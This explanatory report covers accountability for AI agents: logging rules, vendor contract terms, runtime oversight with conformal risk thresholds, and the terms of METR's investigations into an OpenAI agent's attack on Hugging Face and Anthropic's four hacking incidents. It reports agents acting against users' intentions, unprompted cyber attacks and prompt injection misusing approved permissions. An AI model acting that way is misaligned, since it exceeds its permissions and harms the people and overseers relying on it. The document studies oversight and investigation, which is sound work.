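| Joint guidance from cyber agencies | Logs of inputs, outputs, intermediate steps and errors; version control and integrity checks for model files | No |
| Singapore's framework | An identity for each agent, tied to a responsible person or department; monitoring and logs after launch | No |
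| PRA's principles | An inventory of models, including vendors' models, with evidence of testing | Supervisors expect the banks it covers to comply |
| DORA | A register of technology contracts and a record of every technology incident | Yes, for financial firms in the EU |

DORA has the strongest access requirements. If a supplier supports a critical function, the contract must give the bank and its regulator the right to inspect and audit that supplier. But DORA does not require a log of every tool call, so a bank could have excellent supplier records and still be unable to explain a particular transfer.

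The shop has some duties under general law. If its agent emailed one customer's details to another, UK data protection law would require the shop to document the breach. The shop would also have to tell the regulator, normally within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Without a log, it would struggle to establish whose details the agent had sent.

### What contracts decide

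The shop's access to its vendor's records depends mostly on the contract. In February 2026 the law firm Clifford Chance pointed out that in deals for agents, the supplier controls the agent's conduct while the customer bears the consequences. This describes the shop well if it rents a finished product. It is less true of a company that writes its own harness and issues broad credentials, because that company controls much of the agent's conduct itself.

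Four subjects matter most after an incident:

| Subject | A term that leaves the shop exposed | A term that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The vendor provides a summary of each run | The shop can export complete logs for a year, and the vendor stops deleting them when the shop reports an incident |
| Changes | The vendor may update the service at any time | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new model, harness or default setting, except for urgent security fixes |
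| Audit | The vendor supplies a security certificate each year | After a serious incident, an independent examiner may inspect the relevant logs and configuration |
| Behaviour | The vendor supplies the agent "as is" | The vendor guarantees that the refund limit works, that the named model is running and that the log is complete |

The duty to stop deletion is easy to overlook. If the vendor deletes run logs after 30 days and a customer disputes a refund on day 25, the shop has five days to get the evidence. A clause requiring the vendor to keep the relevant logs on request puts little burden on the vendor.

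Audit rights are harder to grant. A vendor with 10,000 customers can't let each of them search its servers, and one customer's auditor might see another's data. A reasonable compromise is to have an independent examiner look only at the disputed runs. A product vendor also can't pass on audit rights it doesn't have, and if it rents its model from a developer that keeps no prompts, the developer has no copy to inspect.

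No vendor can honestly guarantee that a model will never take an unauthorised action, because no practical number of clean tests could justify that guarantee. A vendor could still agree to pay for losses from such actions, but it would then be selling insurance and would charge for the risk. It can reasonably guarantee the parts it controls, such as the harness's refund limit.

Even a good guarantee may be worth little if the contract caps the vendor's liability. A common cap is the fees paid over the previous 12 months. If the shop pays £200 a month and a harness bug sends out £14,000 in refunds, it could recover at most £2,400. One reason vendors set such caps is that they can't see how much money each customer lets its agent handle. A higher cap that applies only when the refund limit fails would put that risk on the vendor, which can fix the code.

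A small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can keep its own records by running the refund tool on its own server. Every refund request then passes through software that the shop controls and logs. The shop would lack the full prompt, but it would have the amount, the card and the time of each request, regardless of what the vendor kept.

### Approving the system or evidencing each action

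Regulators and companies also have to decide whether to oversee the model or system as a whole, or its individual actions. One view is that someone should approve the model or the whole system before use, and check it again when it changes. The other is that the deployer should have evidence for each consequential action. Sirkkavaara and Wehrung debated these views in *Article 14 at runtime*, a forum discussion about human oversight.

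Approval is workable because a regulator with 50 staff can examine a few hundred systems, though not billions of tool calls. Approval also comes before anyone has lost money, whereas a log entry may come too late. OpenAI's harness experiment supports approving whole systems, since the harness and prompt seemed to make a large difference to the model's conduct.

Wehrung accepts that some evidence from use is necessary but thinks it should not replace accountability for the design. Wehrung draws a comparison with banks, which rely on clear responsibilities, audits of critical actions and investigations when something goes wrong, rather than having someone review every keystroke. Wehrung also warns that a monitoring tool can be as opaque as the model it monitors. The deployer would then be using a system it isn't allowed to inspect to prove its compliance.

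Sirkkavaara argues that approval covers only what the designers intended, not what attackers or accidents cause. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker uses approved permissions for a purpose nobody approved. Sirkkavaara calls approval without a record of actions "governance-by-affidavit", and says the banking comparison supports the opposite conclusion, because banks score every card payment for fraud and pass a small fraction to staff.

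The proposed software would also decide whether to permit each consequential action, refuse it or send it to a person, and would record the reason. It would estimate the action's risk and how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose the shop holds any refund whose risk might exceed 0.5. A refund with an estimated risk of 0.4 would go through if the range were 0.35 to 0.45, but would wait for a person if the range were 0.15 to 0.85.

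One way to control how many actions the software holds is conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past cases. The shop takes 999 refunds that it knows were harmless, scores each for risk and sets the threshold at the 990th lowest score. If the next harmless refund comes from the same mix of cases, its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most

(1,000 − 990) / 1,000 = 1%

This limits false alarms but not missed frauds. The limit also fails when customers or fraudsters change their habits, so Sirkkavaara wants the threshold to adjust as results come in. Sirkkavaara promotes Vaara, an open-source tool that works this way, so the claim that the law requires something like it deserves some caution. Article 14 requires people to be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system, in proportion to its risks, but it does not mention a decision for each action.

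Human review takes the most staff time. If a large deployer's agents make 50,000 runs a day with two tool calls each, holding 1% of the calls for review means 1,000 reviews a day. At two minutes each, they take about 33 hours, or the full working day of about four people.

A deployer that wrongly relies on approval may discover a bad refund after months of runs, when nobody can recreate the missing records. Collecting unnecessary evidence wastes staff time and some storage, and at worst the customer data in the logs leaks. A leak can't be undone either, but the deployer can reduce the risk by keeping less text and deleting it sooner.

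Recording an action takes far less work than having a person judge it, so it makes sense to record every consequential action and hold only the riskiest few for review. Approval is still the right way to decide which permissions the agent gets. Wehrung and Sirkkavaara came close to this position, agreeing that recording and approval depend on each other.

### Access for the people harmed and for regulators

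A person harmed by an agent seldom has a right to read its log. Under data protection law, a customer of the shop can ask for the personal data it holds about them, but not for the system prompt. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems, but this right has the same problem with dates as Article 73.

New EU product liability rules will soon give injured people a stronger right to evidence. The rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A company that keeps no logs could therefore find it harder to defend itself. The rules protect individuals, not businesses, and exclude data used for professional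 purposes, so they would not have helped PocketOS.

Regulators can demand more. Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must give authorities the system's automatic logs when they make a reasoned request. For other agents, authorities rely on general powers, such as those of data protection regulators and the police. Some organisations disclose incidents voluntarily. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it declared its own incident, and later published a 35-page technical report.

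### The terms given to METR

Independent investigators have no legal right of access and must negotiate for it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July 2026 METR asked for investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR had already documented 44 earlier cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

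OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation on 29 July. Wijk and colleagues had seven questions. Six resembled those on METR's own list, and OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate. The investigators therefore got transcripts and interviews, but could not run the main model or look for causes in its training data.

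Anthropic's later agreement, on its four hacking incidents, was broader:

| | OpenAI, on the Hugging Face attack | Anthropic, on its four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | METR and Redwood Research | METR |
| Time | Six days on site, after an initial plan for two | Eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agree |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 that OpenAI selected, from an 18-day period | Wide access, including runs from outside the period of the incidents |
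| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |

Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. But an extension needs both sides' agreement, so the company could still end the work after eight weeks.

The right to publish matters as much as access. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR and Redwood Research had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. Anthropic's veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues was more restrictive.

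Anthropic changed its terms in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and stated that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

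METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how these terms work in practice. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose the removals, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

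Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which is better than cutting text without telling them, but they can't check METR's reasoning. The subject was how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, information that is unusually useful to competitors. A report on a break-in might need fewer cuts, though it could contain details that help attackers.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong praised the investigators' work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* but said it was not truly independent, because their future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. This criticism is fair, and it applies to Anthropic too. Either company could offer worse terms next time, so an investigator who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften criticism. In the accord that Anthropic signed at the White House, AI companies pledged to work with independent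 evaluators, but a pledge does not give investigators an enforceable right.

In aviation, state investigators can usually take the flight recorders after a crash and publish their findings without the airline's permission. A public body with similar powers over AI incidents could examine a company that refused to cooperate. It would need staff who can interpret agent transcripts that run to millions of tokens. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said of the METR team that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.
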